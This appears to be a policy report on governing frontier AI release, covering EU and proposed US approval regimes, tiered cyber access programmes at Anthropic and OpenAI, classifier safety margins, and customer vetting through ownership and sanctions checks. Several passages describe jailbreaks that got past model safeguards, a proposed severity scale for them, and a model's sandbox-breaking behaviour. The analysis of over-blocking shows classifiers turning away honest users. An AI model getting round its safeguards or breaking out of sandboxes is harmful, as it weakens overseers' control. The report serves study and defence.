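RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which gives officials access to models under a published law. Under Article 91, they can request information and documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, evaluate such a model, require access to it and bring in independent experts. These powers are the EU's main way to check what a developer says about its own model.

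In the EU, however, a company can release a model without waiting for the AI Office's permission. This is because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as METR notes in a guide to frontier AI regulation, excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If an evaluation later reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model under Article 93, though withdrawal would come too late for an open-weight model. A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which gives it a clearer route of appeal than OpenAI had in June.

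The EU's code of practice for these models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate access" but does not define the term. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator.

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act concern the model and its provider. An evaluation could show that a model readily helps with fraud or surveillance, and the provider might then have to improve its safeguards. But the AI Office does not approve individual customers. Other parts of the Act ban certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and authorities enforce those bans separately.

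### Three bills in the US Congress

Three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

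Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verification organisations to examine models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, which Trahan has since revised, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, with higher tiers of coverage based on how much the developer had spent on AI over three years, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation explained.

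Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations for testing. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect turn the Trump administration's informal practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public, or even the company's own staff, could use them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's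 models gain capability. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, by which time developers may have released several more generations of models.

Hashim and colleagues describe no provision for vetting customers in any of the three bills. A regulator could perhaps approve a model on condition that the developer checks who uses it, and this would be the most likely way for the bills to lead to customer vetting. The table compares the bills with existing arrangements.

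| | Who decides | Published criteria | Power to refuse | Appeal | Reaches customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own review | The developer | Safety framework and terms of service | On its own service only | To the developer | Yes |
| US government preview | Federal agencies together with the developer | None; the threshold is classified | None in the order, strong pressure in practice | None in the order | Only during the preview |
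| EU AI Act | The AI Office and the Commission | Set out in law | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | EU courts | No |
| Three US bills (proposed) | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Binding safety standards in SAFE, none in FRONTIER | Blocking a dangerous model | US courts, which can normally review agency decisions | Not directly |

### Should the law require approval?

The case for a statute has become stronger because the US government already acts as though it had one. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that the administration now influences the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. With no public rules, officials could secretly give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other. They could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's go ahead. The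 think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly, require the government to disclose how it uses it, and let companies challenge its decisions in court.

There would be a good argument for requiring approval even if every official behaved well. A developer profits from releasing a model, while much of the harm falls on people who have no contract with it, such as the targets of a romance scam. A developer that delays a release to fix a safety problem may also lose business to one that does not, and a legal requirement would make both wait. For open-weight models, approval is useful only before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, adds that private auditors cannot yet do this work because there is no independent market for auditing. It proposes that the government do the checking at first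 and gradually hand the work to auditors it has approved, while keeping the authority to step in when they fail.

Opponents' most immediate worry is delay. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models abroad. Delay can also harm security, since defenders have to wait for tools that would help them find and fix weaknesses. Thirteen days for GPT-5.6 was not long, but a regulator with too few staff could take months over each model or approve models without examining them properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about one proposed framework, whose requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every release. It also notes that there are only about five frontier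 developers, so the government might test their models faster than a new private industry could. Congress could set a deadline after which a model counts as approved, but then models would get through unexamined whenever the regulator was busiest. Keeping reviews both quick and thorough therefore depends largely on whether Congress pays for enough qualified testers.

Another objection is that licensing protects the companies that are already ahead. A large developer can afford lawyers and evaluation teams, and a new competitor may not be able to. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, which does not reassure sceptics. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers, which is the purpose of thresholds like those in the July version of FRONTIER. But spending and computing power are only rough guides to danger.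 A developer that had cheaply copied a stronger model's abilities through distillation might fall under the limit, even though its model could be as useful to a criminal group as one that cost far more to train.

The hardest objection to answer is that approval gives power to whoever grants it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a White House that vets models before release can extract concessions from developers, who need its approval to earn revenue from those models. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict speech. The institute compares this with China, where the government can veto AI products and decide what they may output. The danger is greater if the reviewing government wants to use AI against its own citizens.

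The Center for American Progress shares much of this fear but draws the opposite conclusion, because it thinks a statute that set limits would be safer than the present arrangement, which has none. The disagreement depends on whether courts could restrain the executive. Just Security expects judges to stop any permit scheme that lacks a basis in statute. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and OpenAI chose to cooperate. A frontier model may lead the market for only a few months, so a developer could lose most of its model's value even if it won its case. A company that depends on government contracts has even less reason to sue.

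A statute would therefore protect developers better if it allowed refusal only on listed grounds, required written reasons and gave companies a hearing within days. Their protection would also depend on who holds the power. All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. In June 2026 that secretary issued the order against Anthropic and warned OpenAI not to launch without more approvals. Congress could give the decision to a body more independent of the president, but it might be slower to act on secret intelligence about an urgent threat.

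## Deciding which capabilities to restrict and setting access tiers

The reviewer, whether a developer or a government, first has to choose which capabilities to restrict. A frontier model can translate a letter, correct a payroll program and find a security flaw in a bank's server. Restricting everything would destroy most of the model's value, but without any restrictions attackers would get the same help as everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI both withhold a few capabilities from the general public and grant them in stages to customers who pass checks.

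### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability only when the potential harm is high, other remedies fall short and a targeted restriction is possible. To show how restrictions can hinder honest users, their paper *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* describes a model that refuses to produce any text about violence, and so cannot help anyone analyse a violent novel. Someone who steps in later, such as a social media company removing a fake account, can see what a person did with the model's output.

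To compare the harm a restriction prevents with the benefit it destroys, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

- **Value ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a legitimate use)
- **Targetedness ratio** = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

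If the product of the value ratio and the targetedness ratio is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than good. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). 100 are attackers and 9,900 are defenders testing their own systems, and the average attack does 500 times as much harm as the average test does good. The value ratio is then about 5. A classifier cannot tell the groups apart, because they ask for the same thing, so it blocks 95 per cent of each and the targetedness ratio is 1. The product is about 5, which justifies the block, but 9,405 defenders lose a useful tool.

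If the developer vets the defenders and exempts nine in ten of them, the share of defenders blocked falls to 9.5 per cent, the targetedness ratio rises to 10 and the product rises to about 50. This is the basic case for access tiers. It depends on good vetting, since an attacker who passes gets the capability with no block.

These numbers are invented, and a real reviewer will rarely have good estimates of any of them. A more practical method is to work through four questions in order, stopping once an answer shows that a restriction would be pointless.

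**How much does the model add to tools already available?** Anderljung and Hazell do not list this as a separate condition, but reviewers should consider it first, because restricting a capability that attackers can easily get elsewhere mainly inconveniences honest users. A high score on a dangerous task does not answer the question by itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model, with its safeguards off, solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated hacking exercise in all 12 runs. To learn what restricting Astra would achieve, a reviewer would also have to run the exercise on models that attackers can already use.

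Anthropic has published one such comparison, between two of its own models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of a set of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled rediscovered 81.3 per cent. That gap is modest, but Anthropic also cites an unnamed security firm that found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. The stronger model's advantage may therefore be greatest on the hardest flaws. The comparison will change as other models catch up, so a reviewer needs to repeat it after each major release.

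**How severe is the harm?** In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within a few hours, on a six-year-old laptop, it listed more than 40,000, including some it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell argue that harm on this scale justifies considerable effort to prevent misuse, even if the model's medical benefits are larger overall.

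**Would other defences be enough?** Protecting a population against an unknown poison is hard, and punishment comes too late. However, a poisoner also has to make the substance, so companies that synthesise chemicals can screen their orders. Anderljung and Hazell think such controls probably matter more than limits on the model. For less severe harms, later defences may be enough. They cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in filtering.

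The form a restriction should take depends mostly on how much lawful use would be lost. Developers can choose not to release tools that have almost no lawful use, such as DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from pictures of women. For a drug-discovery model, which has many lawful uses, Anderljung and Hazell suggest hosted access with a filter that withholds compounds above a set toxicity, and an approval process for scientists who need those results to develop countermeasures.

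### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which initially gave roughly 50 selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had similarly capable models. They found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. It added partners periodically, in consultation with the US government, and planned to introduce a more systematic application process later.

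On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, the form available to everyone, had classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a request triggered a classifier, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. This is less frustrating than a refusal. Somebody who asks Fable for help with an attack also gets no more than Opus 4.8 would give, so Fable's release adds little to what attackers could already buy.

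The cybersecurity classifiers covered more than writing exploits because the model could carry out several other stages of a break-in by itself. Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks in Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to bypass the safeguards.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of biology requests related to weapons. For Fable 5, it diverted most requests in biology and chemistry, partly because it feared that well-resourced groups would use the model for dangerous research. It also had evidence that the model was becoming useful for laboratory work. Without special training, Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than dedicated protein models did. A similar skill might help somebody design a dangerous virus.

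Mythos 5 was the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic planned a second programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. A vaccine laboratory would get no help with hacking, which would limit the damage if someone malicious gained access to one of its accounts.

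In August Anthropic added a more limited kind of access. Enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, but they received only a list of flaws and suggested patches and could not give Mythos their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. Scan-only access suits a hospital that wants to repair its software and does not need to write exploits. It is less safe if customers can submit someone else's code, because attackers can also use a list of flaws.

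### Anthropic's three verified tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already reduced the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that the programme would have three tiers and include Mythos.

All three tiers include the same models, up to November's Mythos 5.2, but each tier's safeguards allow different work. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds exploit development and penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses). Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models. No tier permits extortion, election interference or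 any request with a stated malicious intent.

The checks become stricter with each tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. This evidence qualifies them only for Defense Access, usually within two days. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A fraud ring would find it harder to meet these requirements than to invent a company name.

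Anthropic also sets security conditions that make stolen accounts less useful. Participants must replace their API keys at least every seven days, so the ShinyHunters intruders could not have used the same key for three weeks. However, applicants self-certify that they meet these conditions, and one that lies about its business may also lie about its security.

An honest organisation can still fail review. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists the risk that somebody will divert the capability or force the organisation to hand over access, and says Anthropic will be more cautious where the customers are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. On these grounds, a reviewer could refuse the honest telephone company from the first section if its government could later take over its account.

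### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) sets out three access tiers: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as penetration testing.

OpenAI used two requests to show how its access tiers differ in what they permit. The first asked for code to demonstrate a published flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive help, such as a scanner for affected software versions, while the version for verified defenders wrote the code. The second request was to try the code against a live server. The version for verified defenders declined, and GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

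In August OpenAI added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). With standard access, there are now three. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. An organisation must fill in a form and pass a check on the business, and OpenAI then judges whether it is suitable, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Red requires separate approval. Even after approval, safeguards are not reduced until an administrator enables this for particular users or projects.

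An organisation with Red access has to apply separately for OpenAI's newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. The model, released in November, finds and fixes flaws better than its predecessors, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training it to stay within the limits that researchers set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI first offered the model to a small number of approved customers because it feared that attackers could misuse it.

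| Tier | Work permitted | Who may apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; multi-factor sign-in |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of professional work; staff background checks |
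| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: standard | Secure code review, patching | Any customer | No special check |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and security key, or business check |
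| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Separate approval; single sign-on; extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

The two programmes differ most in how they treat small defenders. Anthropic includes Mythos in every tier, so an independent researcher with Defense Access can use its strongest cyber model for defensive work. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue customers on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but keeps standard safeguards on Astra and both GPT-6.2 models unless the customer has Red. Fried (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, that only a limited group of testers would get Astra's full power. OpenAI is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

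OpenAI's approach limits the harm that an unsuitable Blue customer can do, but it sends honest ones to an older model whenever the newest one refuses. Anthropic's approach helps honest customers more, but it relies on classifiers to distinguish defensive from offensive work when customers have a plausible reason to ask about both.

### The safety margin

Requests range from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, and a classifier needs a threshold for which ones to block. If Anthropic set the threshold exactly where danger began, small mistakes would let harmful requests through. It therefore sets the threshold lower and knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and explains that Fable 5 had a much larger one than any earlier model.

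The margin also helps against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks only get the model to answer requests slightly past the point where it would normally start refusing, and those answers are probably harmless. Getting answers to dangerous requests takes a jailbreak that works across the whole margin.

The safeguards also inconvenience honest users. At launch the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but malicious sessions are probably far rarer. Suppose 4 per cent of a million sessions trigger a classifier, and 100 of the million are malicious. Even if the classifiers catch all 100, the other 39,900 affected sessions belong to honest users. The effect also varies widely by profession. A novelist might never notice the safeguards, while a biologist in June found that most questions about biology went to the weaker model.

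Anthropic has since narrowed the margin twice. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that Fable 5.1, released in September, would have 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and roughly 60 per cent fewer on cybersecurity for some users. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology, Pogorelec reports. Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

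Anthropic considers the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as robust as before, which is possible because a more accurate classifier can allow more harmless requests without allowing more dangerous ones. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to narrow the safety margin. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards' interventions. A fall in blocked requests does not show whether the classifier became more accurate or more lenient. An outside evaluator could test this by running the same dangerous requests on both versions.

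### How serious is a jailbreak?

No set of classifiers is likely to stop every jailbreak, so a reviewer also has to decide how to respond when somebody reports one. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded with the order that took the model offline. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupted routine coding and debugging more often.

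The finding looked very different after the comparison with weaker models, and neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed way to judge it. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
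- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can obtain the technique.

Suppose a researcher finds a short prompt that makes a public model point out weaknesses in one brand of website software. The prompt works on the first attempt, and somebody has already posted it on a popular forum. But two older models identify the same weaknesses when asked normally. On an invented scale from 0 to 3, a reviewer might score the prompt 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponisation and 3 for discoverability. The developer should stop the prompt from working, but would have little reason to withdraw the model because the public can already get the same information.

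Adding up these scores would be a mistake, because two jailbreaks with the same total can pose very different risks. The total here is 7. Another jailbreak might also total 7, with 3 for capability gain, 3 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability. It would give experts powerful new help with many kinds of attack, but it would take days of skilled work and only its finder would know it. If a capable state found it too, it would be far more dangerous than the first. Anthropic's June proposal gave no rule for combining the scores. A sensible rule would start with capability gain and breadth, which determine how much harm is possible, and use ease and discoverability to decide how quickly to act.

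Anthropic is most concerned about "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic says outside testers found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing before Fable 5's launch, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

### Why fraud, propaganda and surveillance fit tiers badly

Cybersecurity suits access tiers because the most dangerous requests, such as those for working exploits, are fairly easy to recognise, and most people never need to make them. Those who do are often professionals with certificates, employers and published work that a reviewer can check. Advanced biology is similar, since researchers usually work for a laboratory or company. A developer can therefore block a small set of requests by default and allow them only for the few customers it has vetted.

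Fraud has none of these features. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a message written to trick a particular person can look just like a marketing email. Suppose 10 million people ask a model for a friendly message to someone they have just met online, and 1,000 of them are scammers. If the harm of a misuse is again 500 times the benefit of a legitimate use, the value ratio is 0.05. A classifier that caught 80 per cent of the scammers and wrongly blocked 5 per cent of honest users, or about half a million people, would have a targetedness ratio of 16. The product of the two ratios is 0.8, so the restriction would do more harm than good.

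Restricting the best models would also achieve little, because cheaper ones write convincing messages too. Banks, messaging services and the police have a better chance to intervene because they can see the payment or the victim's complaint.

Propaganda is similar, but it depends on an audience. Anderljung and Hazell note that an influence campaign on social media needs accounts that look authentic, and that platforms could make these harder to obtain by checking identities or charging a small fee. The French agency LKM had enough articles but too few readers, and a better writing model would not have brought it more readers.

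Surveillance is a harder case because the potential harm is severe and other defences may not exist. A bank can block a payment to a scammer, but a citizen whose own government is watching may have no court or police force to turn to. These are good reasons to restrict the capability, but the developer cannot separate it from legitimate uses. The consultant in Mali needed software to organise telephone records, and an honest telephone company needs very similar software to send bills. Blocking such requests for everybody would prevent far too much legitimate work, so the developer has to refuse particular customers instead.

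Stricter tiers for whole models would not solve this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that an independent body assign each AI system to one of three tiers, called learning, exploration and frontier. The body would consider the system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The system would go in the highest tier that any of these factors indicated, so a developer could not obtain wider access for a powerful model by calling it educational. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems.

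This would take the decision away from companies that profit from release. It would also restrict far more than the split between Fable and Mythos does, because even a translator would have to pass vetting to use a frontier model. Fraudsters would lose little, since the lowest tier would allow anonymous use of models that could still write convincing love letters for romance scams.

A tier based on volume may be more useful. Few customers need to run thousands of personas at once, as the Chinese dating-app studio did. Anderljung and Hazell suggest watching for users who repeatedly produce suspicious material, then investigating them or reducing their access. A developer could also let anyone send a normal number of messages but require approval for very large campaigns. It should keep the threshold private, because operators who knew it could split their work among accounts to stay below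 it.

The translation agency, the lender and the interior ministry from the first section would all have to apply for a tier like this, as would call centres, charities and airlines. Their requests would look much alike, so the reviewer would have to decide mainly by who the applicants are and what they intend to do.

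## Checking who the customer is and who owns it

A developer that wants to refuse a fraud ring or a security service first has to find out that it is dealing with one. Reviewers do this with a know-your-customer check. They confirm that the applicant is who it claims to be, find its owners, compare all the names with government lists and apply any rules about countries. They then decide whether to approve the applicant, and repeat the checks later.

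The procedure should work best against the translation agency from the first section and worst against the lender, which hides only its purpose.

### Verifying the person or company

To check an individual, the reviewer needs to know that an identity document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. Software usually compares a photograph of the document with a live selfie. Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026, and it may require one after somebody uses Claude from a country it does not serve or resells access without permission, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). In July it added a "Verification Data" category to its privacy policy for consumer accounts, but the change did not apply to business accounts, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language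 for Claude Users* (2026).

When the customer is a company, the reviewer looks up its registration number in an official register, confirms its address and checks that the applicant has authority to act for it. The reviewer can confirm that authority by calling the company on a number from an independent source. The call would expose an impostor using a real firm's name, as the scammers in Cambodia did with American law firms.

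These checks catch invented people and companies. They are weaker if the reviewer accepts only a photograph of a passport, because such images can be faked, as the network near Poipet did with ChatGPT. Reading the electronic chip in a modern passport is much safer, but neither method stops a criminal group that applies through a real person with a real passport.

The lender and the interior ministry both pass these checks easily, although the ministry's name at least gives the reviewer a reason to look more closely. The reviewer has no such clue when an official applies as a private individual, because a passport does not show who employs its holder.

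### Finding the beneficial owners

A customer's registered shareholder may be another company, which may belong to a third. The reviewer asks the applicant for a chart of its owners and follows each branch upwards until it ends in a person, a government or a company with widely traded shares. The reviewer also needs to ask who can appoint the directors, since a private agreement can give that power to someone with a small stake.

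Banks commonly record anyone who owns 25 per cent or more of a company. Five members of a fraud ring who held 20 per cent each would all fall below that threshold, which is one reason American banks must also identify a person who controls the business.

The applicant supplies the ownership chart, so the reviewer has to check it against another source, but public records are often thin. In November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that opened member states' ownership registers to the general public. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners to it. A reviewer may therefore have only the applicant's statements and the documents the applicant chose to provide.

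If the translation agency's director has let the ring use his name, the ownership chart will show him as sole owner. An interview might expose him, because he may be unable to describe the agency's clients or explain how it pays for its access. The lender's chart is accurate and shows nothing worrying. The telephone company's chart would show whether the state owns shares, but not whether the state can give the company orders without owning any.

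### Matching names against government lists

The reviewer can check the names of the applicant, its directors and its owners against government lists of restricted people and organisations. The US Treasury publishes a list of those Americans may not do business with. The Commerce Department's Entity List covers foreign organisations that need a licence to receive some or all American exports.

All the lists include only offenders that somebody has already investigated. The Treasury did not sanction the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate it accused of running scam compounds, until October 2025, years after such compounds had become notorious. A company that the same people formed last month would not be on any list. Some surveillance vendors and police forces are listed, such as the Israeli spyware company NSO Group, which has been on the Entity List since 2021, and police bureaus in Xinjiang,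 which have been on it since 2019. But most interior ministries are not on any list, nor are lenders that have never violated sanctions.

Spelling also makes matching difficult, because a name in Arabic, Khmer or Chinese can have several versions in the Latin alphabet. A search for exact matches will miss some of them, while a looser search will flag honest people who share a name with an offender. The reviewer can usually tell the two apart by date of birth and nationality, which is another reason to ask for identity documents.

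A listed owner can also apply through an unlisted company. Under the Treasury's 50 per cent rule, as set out in guidance from 2014, restrictions on listed people and organisations extend automatically to any company in which they together own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. The rule concerns only ownership, so it does not automatically block a company that a listed person controls through a smaller stake, though the Treasury advises caution with such companies.

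The Commerce Department's affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025, would apply Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one listed organisation or by several together, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the part of the department that runs export controls. The department modelled the rule on the Treasury's affiliates rule, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

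Six weeks later the government suspended the rule for a year. The White House presented the suspension as part of an agreement with China, although it applied to all countries. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through 10 January 2027. For now, an unlisted subsidiary is not automatically subject to its parent's Entity List restrictions, though a developer can still refuse it as a customer under its own policy.

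Another Commerce rule, in force since 19 November 2026, defines the relevant owner differently. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. After tracing a customer's owners, a reviewer may therefore have to check them against several definitions.

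### Anthropic's regional rule

Developers can also exclude whole countries, as Anthropic does with China and Russia. Companies from these countries continued to use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) therefore extended the exclusion to organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

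Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A subsidiary in another country may be unable to resist, and could use Claude to build products that end up serving a foreign military. Anthropic also feared that such companies would distil its models to improve their own, and then compete with American and allied firms.

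The last reason is partly commercial, but the rule also costs Anthropic money. An executive told the Financial Times that it would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported that the rule could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

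On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a clarification of the rule, alongside the changes described in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and the clarification took effect on 12 November. Accounts of the new test vary. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the rule excludes a company if people or organisations in an unsupported region own a majority stake in it or control it. A report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), refers to direct or indirect majority control, even of a company registered in a third country. A firm in which a Chinese investor holds 40 per cent and appoints most of the directors would clearly fail if control alone is enough, but might argue that it passes if the investor needs a majority.

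Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) reports that the rule had been in place since the previous year, although Russian media presented the clarification as a new ban. The 2025 announcement supports Meduza's account, because it already treated majority ownership as one example of control. Meduza also reports that the rules exclude employees of companies registered in an unsupported region, even those who work elsewhere. Anthropic would struggle to enforce this with passports and selfies, which do not show where somebody works.

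Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the regional policy part of the contract with business customers. A business that conceals a Chinese parent company is therefore in breach even if it uses Claude only to answer customers' emails, and Anthropic can end the service without proving misuse.

The rule is a rough substitute for judging each company individually. It would exclude a Chinese-owned toy maker in Germany that no intelligence service has ever contacted, but it would not stop a French agency like LKM or an honest-looking lender in London unless their owners were in an excluded country. It would also allow a repressive government in a country that Anthropic serves.

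### A worked example of indirect ownership

The phrase "directly or indirectly" is ambiguous because there is more than one way to count an indirect stake. Suppose a barred parent company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, and the holding company owns 60 per cent of the applicant. Unrelated investors own the rest of both companies.

One method is to multiply the shares along the chain:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

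Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives the parent 36 per cent of the applicant, below the 50 per cent limit, so the applicant passes. The other method is to look for a majority at each link. The parent has a majority of the holding company, so it can choose that company's directors, who can use the holding company's majority of the applicant to choose the applicant's directors. The parent therefore controls both companies, and the reviewer should refuse the application.

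Multiplying the stakes gives the wrong answer here because it measures how much of the applicant's profit would reach the parent if both companies paid it all out. A reviewer is more interested in who can give the applicant orders. Multiplying also lets a parent lower its calculated stake by adding companies to the chain. A third link of 60 per cent would cut the stake to 21.6 per cent, and a fourth to about 13 per cent, although the parent would control the applicant just as firmly.

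The Treasury applies its ownership test at each link in the chain. If a listed parent owns at least half of the holding company, the Treasury treats the holding company as blocked and counts the holding company's whole 60 per cent stake in the applicant. Under the Commerce Department's suspended rule, a company restricted because of its owners likewise counts as a restricted owner itself.

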